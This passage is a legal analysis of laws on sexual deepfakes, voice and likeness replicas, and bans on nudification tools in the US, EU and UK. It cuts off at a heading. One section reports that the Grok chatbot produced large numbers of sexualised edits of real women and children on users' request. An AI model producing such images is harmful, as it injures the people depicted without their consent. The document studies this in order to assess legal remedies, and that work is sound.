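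If the person depicted is an adult, the prosecutor must show that she did not give "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary" consent to publication. Agreeing to the creation of a picture or sending it to one person does not count as consent to publish it. The prosecutor must also show that what the picture depicts is not a matter of public concern and that she had not "voluntarily exposed" it in a public or commercial setting. The "voluntarily exposed" requirement makes sense for real photographs but is odd for fakes, which depict something that never happened. If a woman has posed nude professionally, a defendant might argue that the fake shows nothing she had not already chosen to show. The better answer is that she never exposed herself in the scene he invented, but the wording leaves room for his argument.

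A defendant is guilty only if he publishes "knowingly". Federal courts usually presume that this word applies to the facts that make an act criminal, so a prosecutor will probably have to prove the defendant knew the picture was a fake of a real person who had not agreed to it.

Finally, when the victim is an adult, the publication must either be "intended to cause harm" or actually cause it, "including psychological, financial, or reputational harm". This makes the offence a poor model for a legislator who wants a law without a harm element. The version for victims under 18 has no consent requirement, but the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Proving intent to arouse or gratify does not require proof of harm.

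Legislators elsewhere have combined the same elements in different ways. Michigan's law dates from August 2025. England's offence of sharing sexual deepfakes came into force in January 2024, and its offence of creating them came into force in February 2026. One of the two civil measures in the table is still a bill.

| Law | Forbidden act | Person and content | Realism | Consent and knowledge | Harm element |
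|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, adult victim (crime) | Publishing online | Identifiable person; nudity or sexual conduct | Indistinguishable from an authentic image | No consent; knowing publication | Harm intended or caused |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, victim under 18 (crime) | Publishing online | The same | The same | Knowing publication; consent is irrelevant | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade, or else to arouse |
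| Michigan, 2025 (crime; the victim can also sue) | Making or distributing | Identifiable person; intimate parts or a sexual act | Realistic | No consent; intentional act | Defendant knew or should have known it would cause harm |
| 15 U.S.C. 6851, 2022 (civil) | Disclosing | Identifiable person whose body appears; nudity or sexual conduct | Written for real images | No consent; defendant knew or recklessly ignored this | None |
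| DEFIANCE bill (civil) | Disclosing or soliciting; making or possessing with intent to disclose | Identifiable person; nudity or sexual conduct | Indistinguishable from an authentic image | As in the 2022 law | None |
| England and Wales, sharing (crime) | Sharing or threatening to share | Identifiable person; nudity, underwear or sexual conduct | Appears to be a photograph or film | No consent and no reasonable belief in it | None for basic sharing; a graver form requires intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation |
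| England and Wales, creating (crime) | Making | The same, adults only | The same | The same | None |

The last column matters most when the maker does not intend to harm the victim. For example, a man might make fake nudes of a colleague and post them on a forum for strangers, hoping she never finds out. She feels no distress until she learns about them. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a prosecutor would have to find some other harm, perhaps to her reputation, though the people on the forum may not know who she is, or wait until she discovered the pictures. In Michigan, it is enough that he should have known such pictures would harm her, though he could argue that he took care to keep them from her. In England and Wales, making the pictures is one offence and posting them is another, and neither requires proof of his motive or her distress.

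Congress had reason to write the narrower offence, since a crime that requires harm is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge. In many cases the requirement makes prosecution only slightly harder, because the way someone publishes a fake nude often reveals why he did it. Intent to harm would be easy to prove in the extreme case of James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that one woman and her mother got 31 calls and texts within nine days, some of them threatening sexual assault, and that other messages contained AI-made pictures of the woman having sex with male relatives.

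Strahler was sentenced to 15 years in September 2026, but the length of his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for the new offence because he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. A single count of publishing a deepfake carries at most two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act still filled a gap because, according to Cole, Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes.

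### Can the victim sue?

Prosecutors decide whether to bring a criminal case. The National Association of Attorneys General notes that the TAKE IT DOWN Act contains no express private right of action. A court must order anyone convicted of publishing an image under the Act to pay the victim restitution for losses, but the victim must still prove those losses.

Since 2022 a separate federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 6851, has let people sue over intimate images disclosed without their consent. A claimant can recover either her actual damages or, without proving any loss, $150,000 in liquidated damages, plus legal fees. She can also ask the court for permission to sue under a pseudonym. For real photographs, this statute is the nearest federal equivalent to BIPA, and its liquidated damages are 150 times those BIPA sets for a negligent violation.

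Nobody yet knows whether the 2022 law covers deepfakes. NAAG sets out an argument on each side, both drawn from the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. In that Act, Congress created separate offences for real images and for forgeries but did not amend the 2022 law to mention forgeries, which suggests that the older law covers only real images. But the Act also defines a digital forgery as "any intimate visual depiction" created with software, which suggests that a forgery is one kind of intimate visual depiction, the term the 2022 law uses. The 2022 law's own wording doesn't settle the question either. It protects a person "whose body appears in whole or in part". The naked body in Ana's picture is not hers, but the face is, and a face is part of a body, so a judge could in good faith rule either way.

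The DEFIANCE Act would settle the question by adding deepfakes to the 2022 law. It would cover people who disclose or solicit them, or who make or keep them intending to disclose them. Liquidated damages would remain at $150,000, but would be $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill without opposition in January 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

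Its fixed sum is much larger than BIPA's but easier to justify. By the deterrence formula, if one maker in 20 has to pay, $150,000 is the right penalty for $7,500 of harm, and many victims of a fake nude would think $7,500 too low. But BIPA's defendants are mostly employers and technology companies, while the defendant here may be a 19-year-old who cannot pay $150,000, and few lawyers will take a case against someone who cannot pay. A federal court might also doubt that a victim has standing to sue over a deepfake that its maker intended to send but never did, because *TransUnion* denied standing to people whose false credit flags never left the company's files.

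### The 48-hour removal duty

The other half of the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to platforms and drops most of the criminal half's requirements. Anyone who finds an intimate picture of herself online, real or fake, can send the platform a signed request that identifies the picture, gives her contact details and states her good-faith belief that she did not consent to its publication. The platform must remove the picture within 48 hours and make "reasonable efforts" to remove any known identical copies. She does not have to show harm or intent to cause it, and there is no exception for matters of public concern. Most usefully, she does not have to know who posted the picture.

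This half is almost entirely a fixed rule, with a defined trigger and a deadline. A few phrases still call for judgement, since a court might have to decide what efforts to find copies are reasonable, or whether a flawed request was valid. Congress made the criminal provisions take effect at once but gave platforms a year to prepare, as *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critical commentary, explains.

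The duty applies to covered platforms, which Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes as websites, apps or online services that provide a forum for what their users post. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, counts messaging apps as covered platforms. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are most sites that publish mainly their own material. A site that regularly publishes intimate images without consent as part of its business is covered even if its users post nothing.

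The FTC began enforcement on 19 May 2026. The week before, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit, Discord and X, to remind them of the deadline. The Record reports that he also urged them to go beyond the Act's requirements by sharing "hashes" with two nonprofit organisations that help to block known images. A hash is a short code computed from an image that lets another platform recognise the same file. The Act does not require platforms to tell each other what they have removed, so without such sharing a victim must send a separate request to every site.

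That same month the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. The companies appeared to have no process for requesting removal, and the FTC threatened them with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. This approach is indirect, because the FTC objected to the lack of a removal process and not to the tools themselves, which other laws have begun to ban.

No platform seems to have been sued or penalised for breaching the removal duty by December 2026. In September the FTC was still explaining to the public how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Half a year is a short time for an investigation, and platforms may be complying quietly. But the FTC has published no figures on how many removal requests platforms receive or meet in time, and victims cannot sue a platform under the Act if the FTC does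 nothing. Enforcement of the telemarketing law showed that an agency may act on very few of the complaints it receives.

Federal prosecutors have also targeted whole websites. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized domains that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In October it announced the seizure of two more sites, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) links to child sexual abuse material and intimate images published without consent. A seizure can remove thousands of images even when nobody has identified their makers, and it works against sites that would ignore a removal request.

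### Requests that should fail

A deadline this short can also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures. Cole notes that First Amendment experts and advocates for online speech think the strict 48-hour window could lead to misuse and censorship. Platforms have a financial incentive to delete. Suppose a platform receives a doubtful request and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the FTC would punish it for leaving the picture up. At $53,088 a violation, refusing costs it about $53 on average. A single post earns a platform far less than that, and checking the facts takes staff time. Deleting the picture costs almost nothing, because the Act protects a platform that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful.

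That protection applies only where the facts make unlawful publication "apparent", so a platform that deletes everything without checking might in theory lose it. Few platforms will worry about this, because their terms of service usually let them delete whatever they like.

American copyright law also makes platforms take down material on request, but it has three safeguards that Congress left out of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Someone who sends a copyright notice must declare under penalty of perjury that she is entitled to act for the owner. If she knowingly misrepresents that the material infringes, the person who posted it can sue her. The poster can also send a counter-notice to have the material restored. Adult performers are the most obvious victims of the omission. A stalker who poses as a performer or her agent could have the pictures she sells removed from one site after another, and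 the Act gives her no procedure for getting them back.

No one knows how often this happens, so for now the objection is based on the law's design rather than a record of abuse. It is still a good objection, because Congress could address most of it with little downside. It could let the person who posted a picture contest its removal while the picture stays down, and it could penalise knowingly false requests without burdening honest victims. Extending the deadline would be a worse remedy, because copies of a fake nude spread within hours and the current 48 hours is already a long time for a girl whose classmates have the link.

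### A right over copies of oneself

Many unwanted fakes are not sexual. In April 2023 an anonymous musician calling himself Ghostwriter released a song with AI-generated vocals imitating Drake and The Weeknd, and it drew a large audience before streaming services removed it. Copyright law is poorly suited to such a song because the copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds but not new sounds that imitate them.

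Older state laws on publicity rights protect people against commercial use of their name or likeness, and courts have sometimes extended them to voices. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement in which another singer imitated her. But that decision was about a widely known voice imitated to sell a product, whereas Ghostwriter was not advertising anything and most people's voices are not widely known.

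Tennessee, whose economy depends heavily on music, rewrote its publicity law in 2024. The ELVIS Act (short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) adds voices to names, photographs and likenesses as a form of property that every individual owns. A "voice" is a sound readily identifiable as a particular person's, whether it is her real voice or a simulation. Anyone who makes it available to the public knowing that she has not authorised the use is liable to her, even if he advertises nothing. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the artist's behalf. (Another clause reaches some makers of the software.)

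Under this Tennessee law, as under BIPA, the unauthorised act is itself the legal wrong, so the claimant need not show that anyone mistook the copy for her or that she lost a booking. Harm still matters when damages are calculated. The law lets her recover her actual losses and the profits the defendant made from the copy, but it sets no fixed sum for ordinary claimants. If she can prove neither losses nor profits, she can get a court order to stop the use, but little else.

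Illinois followed BIPA more closely. An amendment to its Right of Publicity Act, in force since January 2025, forbids knowingly distributing an unauthorised "digital replica", a computer-made copy of a person's voice or likeness that a reasonable person would take for the real one. The act allows damages of at least $1,000, even where losses and profits come to less. A companion law covers consent, where performers are often in a weak position. It makes a contract for a digital replica unenforceable if the replica replaces work the performer would have done in person, the contract describes the intended uses too vaguely, and she signed it without a lawyer or a union to represent her.

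Denmark's government proposed a national version in 2025, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. It would amend the Copyright Act to prohibit publishing realistic digital imitations of another person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The protection would cover everyone and last until 50 years after the person's death. Parody and satire would be exempt. The proposal provides for removal of imitations and for compensation under ordinary Danish rules, but it would not create a new crime or set a fixed sum for each imitation. Using copyright law has a practical advantage because platforms already have staff and systems for handling copyright complaints, though it may seem strange because a person's face is not a work she created.

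The equivalent bill in Congress, the NO FAKES Act, would create a federal intellectual property right giving every individual control over digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness, according to Donaldson (2026), writing for the law firm Holland & Knight. Anyone who produces or distributes unauthorised replicas would be liable. Platforms would have to remove replicas that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a revised version of the bill on 18 June 2026.

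The bill then stalled on 30 September, when Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs a different committee, blocked it on the Senate floor, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports. His objection alone was enough to keep the bill from passing without a recorded vote, but the Senate can still hold one. Time is the greater obstacle, because this bill too lapses in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

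Treating a voice as property explains why copying it can be unlawful even when it causes no harm, as with trespass. But property can be sold. BIPA forbids a company to sell Ana's face scan even if she agrees, while the likeness laws exist partly so that people can license their faces and voices for money. A young singer might sign away her digital voice in her first recording contract, and the company could then enforce the right against anyone, including her. The version of NO FAKES introduced in 2025 addressed this risk by limiting licences to ten years for adults and five for minors, though ten years may still be a long time for a singer of 22.

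These rights are also less rigid than they appear. All four laws allow for uses such as news reporting, commentary or satire, and a judge has to decide whether a particular song mocks Drake or merely imitates him. Because a fake nude seldom raises that question, the sexual-deepfake laws come closer to a fixed rule, even though some of them have a harm element and the likeness laws mostly do not.

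### One picture and one song

Suppose Ana studies in Michigan. She would first send a removal request to the company that runs the group chat app, including only the four items the TAKE IT DOWN Act lists. If the company can read its users' messages, the picture should be gone in two days. If the chat is encrypted, the company may be unable to find the picture from her description. In either case, the request won't remove copies already saved to someone's phone.

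She then goes to the police. The picture meets every part of the offence under state or federal law, so the case is strong, but there is no defendant. Her face is visible, the body is naked, the result looks real, and the original photograph from her social media page shows how someone made it. She never consented. Her anxiety and sleeplessness are evidence of psychological harm, and sending the picture to people who know her suggests that the sender intended that harm. In Michigan, the prosecutor would need to show only that the sender should have foreseen it.

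To sue him, she would file a claim against an unnamed person and ask the court for a subpoena, an order requiring the app's operator to hand over its records on the account. Those might include an email address and the internet address from which he signed in. A second subpoena, to the internet provider, would identify the subscriber using that internet address. If the subscriber is a family of three, she has nearly identified him. If it is the college, whose network serves thousands of students, she also needs the college's logs, which it may have deleted by then. If he used a service that hides his location, or an app run from a country that ignores American subpoenas, she cannot trace him this way. Police with a search warrant can sometimes find more, but only if they think a single picture justifies the effort. She cannot collect the $150,000 she has a right to until she can name him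 in the claim.

Mara, an invented singer, plays small venues in Nashville. Somebody trains software on her two albums and uploads a new song in her voice under a made-up artist's name. It gets 40,000 plays. Under the ELVIS Act, she must show that the voice is readily identifiable as hers, that the uploader made it available to the public, and that he knew she had not authorised it. His knowledge is simple to show if he took the recordings without asking, but it may be harder to show that the voice is identifiable as hers. Anyone can compare Ana's fake with her photograph, whereas two singers can sound alike by chance, and only Mara's few hundred regulars would recognise her voice at once. The uploader can say that he asked the software for a husky alto and got one. To show that the voice was copied from hers, she would want an expert witness or, better, his files.

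If she wins, the amount she recovers depends heavily on which law she sues under. At an assumed $4 per thousand plays, the song earned $160, and she could recover only that much in Tennessee if she cannot show that she lost work because of it. The Illinois minimum would give her $1,000. The 2025 version of NO FAKES set $5,000 per work for a claim against an individual, or her actual losses if they were greater. Of these amounts, only the one under NO FAKES would go far toward a lawyer's fees, and she could not collect it unless somebody found the uploader.

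Mara has one advantage over Ana. The uploader wanted to earn money, so the streaming service or its distributor probably has his payment details. The service is also a possible defendant, because once Mara complains it knows that the voice is unauthorised, although it may argue that federal law shields it from liability for what its users upload. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule, which covers Ana, does not apply to Mara's song because the song is not intimate. Unless a law like NO FAKES passes, she depends on the service's own policy to have it removed.

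NO FAKES would also help victims identify anonymous uploaders. Its 2025 version would let a person whose voice or likeness had been copied get a subpoena for the uploader's identity from a court clerk, without first persuading a judge that she had a case. That would save Mara months and thousands of dollars. But a politician could use the same process to find out who made an unflattering parody, and the clerk would have no reason to treat the two requests differently.

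## Bans on tools that make fake nude images

Ana has good claims over the fake nude but nobody to bring them against unless she finds the sender, who may be a student with no money. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) describes both problems as typical and adds that there are too many makers to pursue one by one. The company whose tool made the picture is often a better target. It has to attract customers, so it cannot hide completely, and one change to its software can prevent thousands of pictures.

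Lawmakers have begun to act on this reasoning. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* (2026) describes a shift from penalising people who make or share fake nudes to restricting the tools. Texas and California have passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification services, and in May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban the technology outright. A scandal over a single chatbot broke at the start of 2026, and the UK and the European Union adopted their own rules later that year.

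### Grok's picture editor

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's public account to edit photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

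The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated a higher figure for an 11-day period. It used an AI tool that classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows how applying that share to 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised ones. About 23,000 appeared to show children. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of people who do not exist.

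*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) gives a better idea of how often the person depicted had not agreed. It examined about 50,000 conversations in which X users had Grok generate images, and found that roughly 1,500 (3%) produced a non-consensual intimate image. This is much lower than 41% or 65%, but the earlier counts covered only the days of the surge and included any sexualised picture. At 3%, a million such conversations would still include 30,000 that produced non-consensual intimate images. The targets were mostly women, and many were not celebrities.

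Most of the requests to Grok did not ask for nudity. About 60% asked for a more revealing picture and 54% for a sexualised outfit, while 42% asked it to remove clothing or increase nudity (many requests fell into more than one category). According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok usually refused to produce full nudes but did produce pictures of people in revealing clothes. A law that covers only exposed genitals and breasts would therefore miss many of these pictures.

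On 9 January, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could use the feature but also made it a paid one. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. By then, several governments had demanded information or threatened to suspend the service. Lawsuits against individual users could not have achieved as much in three weeks.

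### Minnesota's ban

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* took effect on 1 August 2026. Its main provision bars anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" an image or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. A separate clause bars everyone, including people with no stake in the service, from advertising or promoting it. A user who requests the image does not violate this law, though other laws may apply.

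The same rule applies to a purpose-built undressing app and a general chatbot, regardless of whether the company intended the pictures, knew about them, or took reasonable precautions. If a determined user gets around a company's good filters, the company can argue that it did not "allow" what it had tried to prevent, but the law does not specify how hard it must try.

The definition of "nudify" has two parts. First, someone must alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part that an original, unaltered image of an identifiable individual did not show. Second, the result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual, which excludes cartoons. Because the first part assumes there is an original, a company may argue that it altered nothing if a user types a celebrity's name and the software invents the whole picture. The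 word "generated" and the many existing photographs of the celebrity would both weaken that argument.

An individual is identifiable if she can recognise herself, if someone else can recognise her, or if personal information displayed with the picture identifies her. This definition protects a woman whose face is cropped out but whose name appears underneath.

Minnesota's legislature borrowed the term "intimate part" from the state's sexual assault law, which lists the inner thigh and groin as well as the buttocks, breasts and genital area. That list makes sense in a law about touching, but when applied to pictures it means that a fake photograph that puts a clothed woman in a bikini may count as nudified because it shows her inner thighs. The ban may therefore cover many of the images that Grok produced, although a company would no doubt argue that a woman in a bikini is not nude.

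The law exempts a service that requires the user's "technical skill" to nudify an image. It defines that skill as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human creator. The exemption protects traditional photo editors, which a skilled user can use to paint a fake nude by hand, but clearly not an app with an "undress" button. Programs that need careful instructions and repeated attempts are less clear, and a court will have to decide whether writing a good prompt is a substantial application of skill. An editor that offers both manual brushes and an AI button probably loses the exemption, because it no longer requires skill.

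Most unusually, the law has no exception for consent. BIPA lets a company scan the face of anyone who has signed a release, and the sexual-deepfake offences described earlier generally apply to pictures of adults only if they did not agree. In Minnesota, an adult performer who wants to sell AI-made nudes of herself cannot lawfully get them from a one-click service, and a patient cannot use one to preview the result of breast surgery. Because the law also defines an intimate part broadly, it could even apply to a swimwear shop that lets customers see images of themselves in its products.

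There are practical reasons for omitting a consent exception. An app cannot easily check consent, since anyone can tick a box saying that the woman in the photograph agreed. Violations are also easier to prove without the exception. An investigator can upload a photograph of a willing colleague, and if the app returns a realistic nude, the case is nearly complete. If consent were a defence, the company could argue that the picture was lawful. But a ban that covers willing adults is harder to justify, and xAI has already sued Minnesota over the law. An exception that required the company to verify the person's identity and agreement would have avoided the oddest results without letting operators rely on a ticked box.

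### The penalty and the private suit

Minnesota's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. A service that nudified 1,000 pictures would face a ceiling of

1,000 × $500,000 = $500 million.

The ceiling could be even higher if a court counted a user's visit to the site, download of the app and use of it as three violations. The law does not specify whether it should. The Illinois legislature made the same mistake with "each violation" in BIPA and took 16 years to correct it.

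The bill as introduced was far harsher. *Bill Summary H.F. 1606* (Pampuch, 2026), a nonpartisan analysis, records a penalty of "not less than $500,000" for each use. The same 1,000 pictures would have cost the company at least $500 million, with no upper limit, and a judge could not have reduced the sum for a small operator or an honest mistake. The legislature later turned the minimum into a maximum, which gave judges that discretion but made the penalty harder to predict. The maximum is still high. If one operator in 20 has to pay, the deterrence formula would justify the full $500,000 only if each use did $25,000 of harm. Some fake nudes do that much damage or more, but a picture that its maker deletes after a minute probably does not.

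The depicted person gets none of this money, which goes towards services for crime victims. She can sue for compensatory damages, including for mental anguish, of up to three times her actual damages. If she proves $8,000 in therapy bills, lost wages and distress, a court can award her up to $24,000. The law has no set award like BIPA's $1,000 or the $150,000 in the federal law on intimate images, so she must prove a loss to receive compensatory damages. She can also ask for punitive damages, a court order and her legal fees.

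The legislature removed the requirement of harm from one part of the private suit. According to Pampuch, the original bill let "a person injured by a violation" sue. The enacted law lets "an individual depicted" in the picture sue. Davis and Pampuch (2026), in *Act Summary Chapter 72*, still describe the claimant as someone injured, but the clause does not contain the word "injured". A woman who has suffered no measurable loss should therefore be able to get an order against the service and recover her lawyer's fees, without the argument over "aggrieved" that took Rosenbach to the Illinois Supreme Court.

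In California, a person depicted in a fake nude image can choose a sum set by the statute instead of proving her loss. But if she sues a company that only helped, she must show that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the making or disclosure of the image. In Minnesota, she doesn't have to prove the company's state of mind, but she must prove her loss to be compensated.

### The European Union

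The EU added its ban to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted a clause into Article 5, the list of prohibited practices, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. The clause bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material.

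A further paragraph limits what this means for the companies that supply such systems. They break the rule in either of two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

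The first heading works as a fixed rule and covers apps marketed as undressing tools, while the second applies a standard to general image generators. The regulation's preamble mentions safeguards such as training a model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Regulators and companies will need experts to argue about whether safeguards meet that test, much as they would in a negligence case, but nobody has to prove that a particular woman suffered.

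A "deployer" (a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority) breaks the rule only if it uses the system in order to make such material. Generating the material by accident does not break the rule, and neither does using a badly protected system for something lawful.

The ban is narrower than Minnesota's. Consent makes the images lawful if it is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A system designed to make nudes should have a reliable way to collect consent and prove it later. The preamble also excludes pictures that leave intimate parts covered and show no sexual activity, so the ban does not cover ordinary bikini edits, which Grok made in large numbers. Grok could still breach the ban through its other output.

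The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and that individuals can complain to them or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains that the limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of €700 million, while a start-up that earns €2 million a year from undressing photographs risks €140,000. In Minnesota, that start-up might have to pay more for a single picture. The lower cap makes sense for an honest start-up whose filter failed, but it is too lenient for a business that makes all its money from fake nudes. The EU could keep the lower cap for firms that breach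 the safeguards rule and remove it for those whose product exists to make such images.

On the first day of the AI Act's ban, the European Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep people from finding nudification apps. This may help more quickly than fines, because a developer in a distant country can ignore a fine more easily than removal from both main app stores. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027, so for now companies must judge for themselves what "adequate" means.

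### The United Kingdom

The UK has made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a service or electronic information. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added the offence to the Sexual Offences Act, and it has been in force since 29 June 2026. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consents to it or connives in it is also guilty.

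Prosecutors need only show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would say the developer made or supplied the tool for creating fake nudes, whatever the developer was thinking. A jury will decide this quickly for an app called something like "Undress Her". A general image generator is harder, because the jury must decide whether the company supplied it for that purpose when creating fake nudes is only one of its many capabilities.

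The defendant has a defence if he proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The UK and the EU both consider safeguards, but the UK puts the burden of proof on the developer. That is sensible because usually only the developer knows what its filters do.

Companies that only host or carry other people's files get separate protection. A site that stores a nudification program for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on the new offence.

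### Using the law of defective products

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think courts can act without any of these statutes. They propose treating an image generator as a product and holding its developer liable under common law for selling it with a defective design. American courts often test a design by weighing its risks against its utility. Under this test, a product is defective if it lacks a safety measure that would prevent more harm than it costs. As an invented example, suppose a filter would cost a company $200,000 a year and prevent 100 fake nudes in that time, each of which would do $7,500 of harm. The filter would prevent $750,000 of harm, so the product is defective without it.

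Under the proposed test, a tool is defective if people can use it to make sexual deepfakes of real individuals anonymously, immediately and untraceably. A developer could avoid liability by making each picture traceable, for example by requiring an account and embedding a hidden mark that leads back to it. The video company Synthesia already marks its videos and keeps a record of each one. The developer could also prevent users from depicting real people, for instance by accepting written prompts but not uploaded photographs. Under the proposal, companies could limit traceability to images and videos of real people, because it may discourage innovation and creative use.

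The victim never bought the product, but many courts now recognise a duty to anyone whom a dangerous product could foreseeably injure. The developer has been compared to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable even though a child pulls the trigger. After the Grok scandal, no developer of an image generator can plausibly claim it did not foresee that people would use its tool to make fake nudes.

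The proposal would give Ana a defendant with money, and traceability would also help her find the sender. But she would face most of the problems she had with the chatbot that gave her bad medical advice. She would have to show an injury that the law recognises and persuade a court that software is a product. American courts have not settled that question, although the judge in the Character.AI case accepted that argument. The proposal would also let victims claim the developer's profits, so courts would not have to measure the loss, but an app that charges a few dollars a picture earns little from any one victim.

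Their choice of AI developers as defendants is also less helpful than it appears. They describe developers as highly profitable, but the richest developers tend to have the strongest filters. Google, by their own account, prohibits sexually explicit output. Many of the worst tools come from small operators that may be as hard to sue as the people who make the images. Their complaint that regulation arrives too late is now weaker, since Minnesota, the UK and the EU had all adopted rules on these tools by the end of July 2026. The proposal remains useful in states that have no such law, and for victims whose images were made before one existed.

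The table sets out what each approach leaves to prove.

| | About the tool | Harm | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, state penalty | It nudified an image, or let a user do so, without requiring skill | None | Irrelevant |
| Minnesota, private suit | The same, and it made the claimant's picture | Actual loss, for compensation | Irrelevant to liability |
| EU ban, supplier | It exists to make such images, or foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards | None | The ban covers images made without explicit consent |
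| UK offence | A reasonable person would say that the defendant made or supplied it for this use | None | The defendant can prove all reasonable steps against non-consensual images |
| Developer liability | Its design lacked a worthwhile safeguard, and it made the claimant's picture | A recognised injury caused by the defect, unless she claims profits | She did not agree to the picture |

In both private suits, Ana has to show which tool made her picture. The file may carry no trace of its origin, and she cannot find the sender, who knows which tool it was. The tools that Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call defective leave no trace, so victims of the most dangerous tools would find it hardest to sue. A public authority avoids this problem because it can upload a test photograph to a tool and check what it produces.

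## Limits set by free speech and other federal law

Minnesota's nudification ban applies even if the person shown consented, the company meant no harm and no one was harmed. xAI is suing the state, arguing that a ban this broad violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A legislature can fairly safely omit a requirement to prove harm from a law about face scans, but because pictures count as speech, a court may strike down a law about pictures that omits it.

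### False and offensive speech

American courts presume that the First Amendment protects speech, however worthless it seems. They make exceptions for a few long-recognised kinds, including fraud, defamation, obscenity and true threats. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the federal government asked the Supreme Court to add depictions of animal cruelty to these exceptions, arguing that their harm to society outweighed their value. The justices refused by eight votes to one and upheld an appeals court's decision to overturn the conviction of a man who had sold videos of dogfights. A court can recognise another exception only if the country has a long tradition of punishing that kind of speech.

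*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) took a similar approach to lies. Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. A federal law made that a crime even if nobody believed him or was harmed by it. Six of the nine justices voted to strike the law down, though no single opinion had a majority. Four of them wrote that laws on fraud and defamation punish falsehoods that do a legally recognised harm, and that speech does not lose its protection just because it is false. The next year, Congress passed a new version that covers only people who lie about medals to get money or some other tangible benefit. A law that banned deepfakes merely because they are false would have the same weakness as the original medal law.

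For speech outside the exceptions, the test a court applies depends largely on whether the law restricts speech because of its content. A limit on the volume of loudspeakers is content-neutral, but a ban on using them to criticise the mayor is content-based. A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by narrowly tailored means. A law fails this requirement if a less restrictive rule would work as well. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial interest and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. Lawyers strongly contest which test applies because most laws fail the first and many pass the second.

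### Sharing real intimate images

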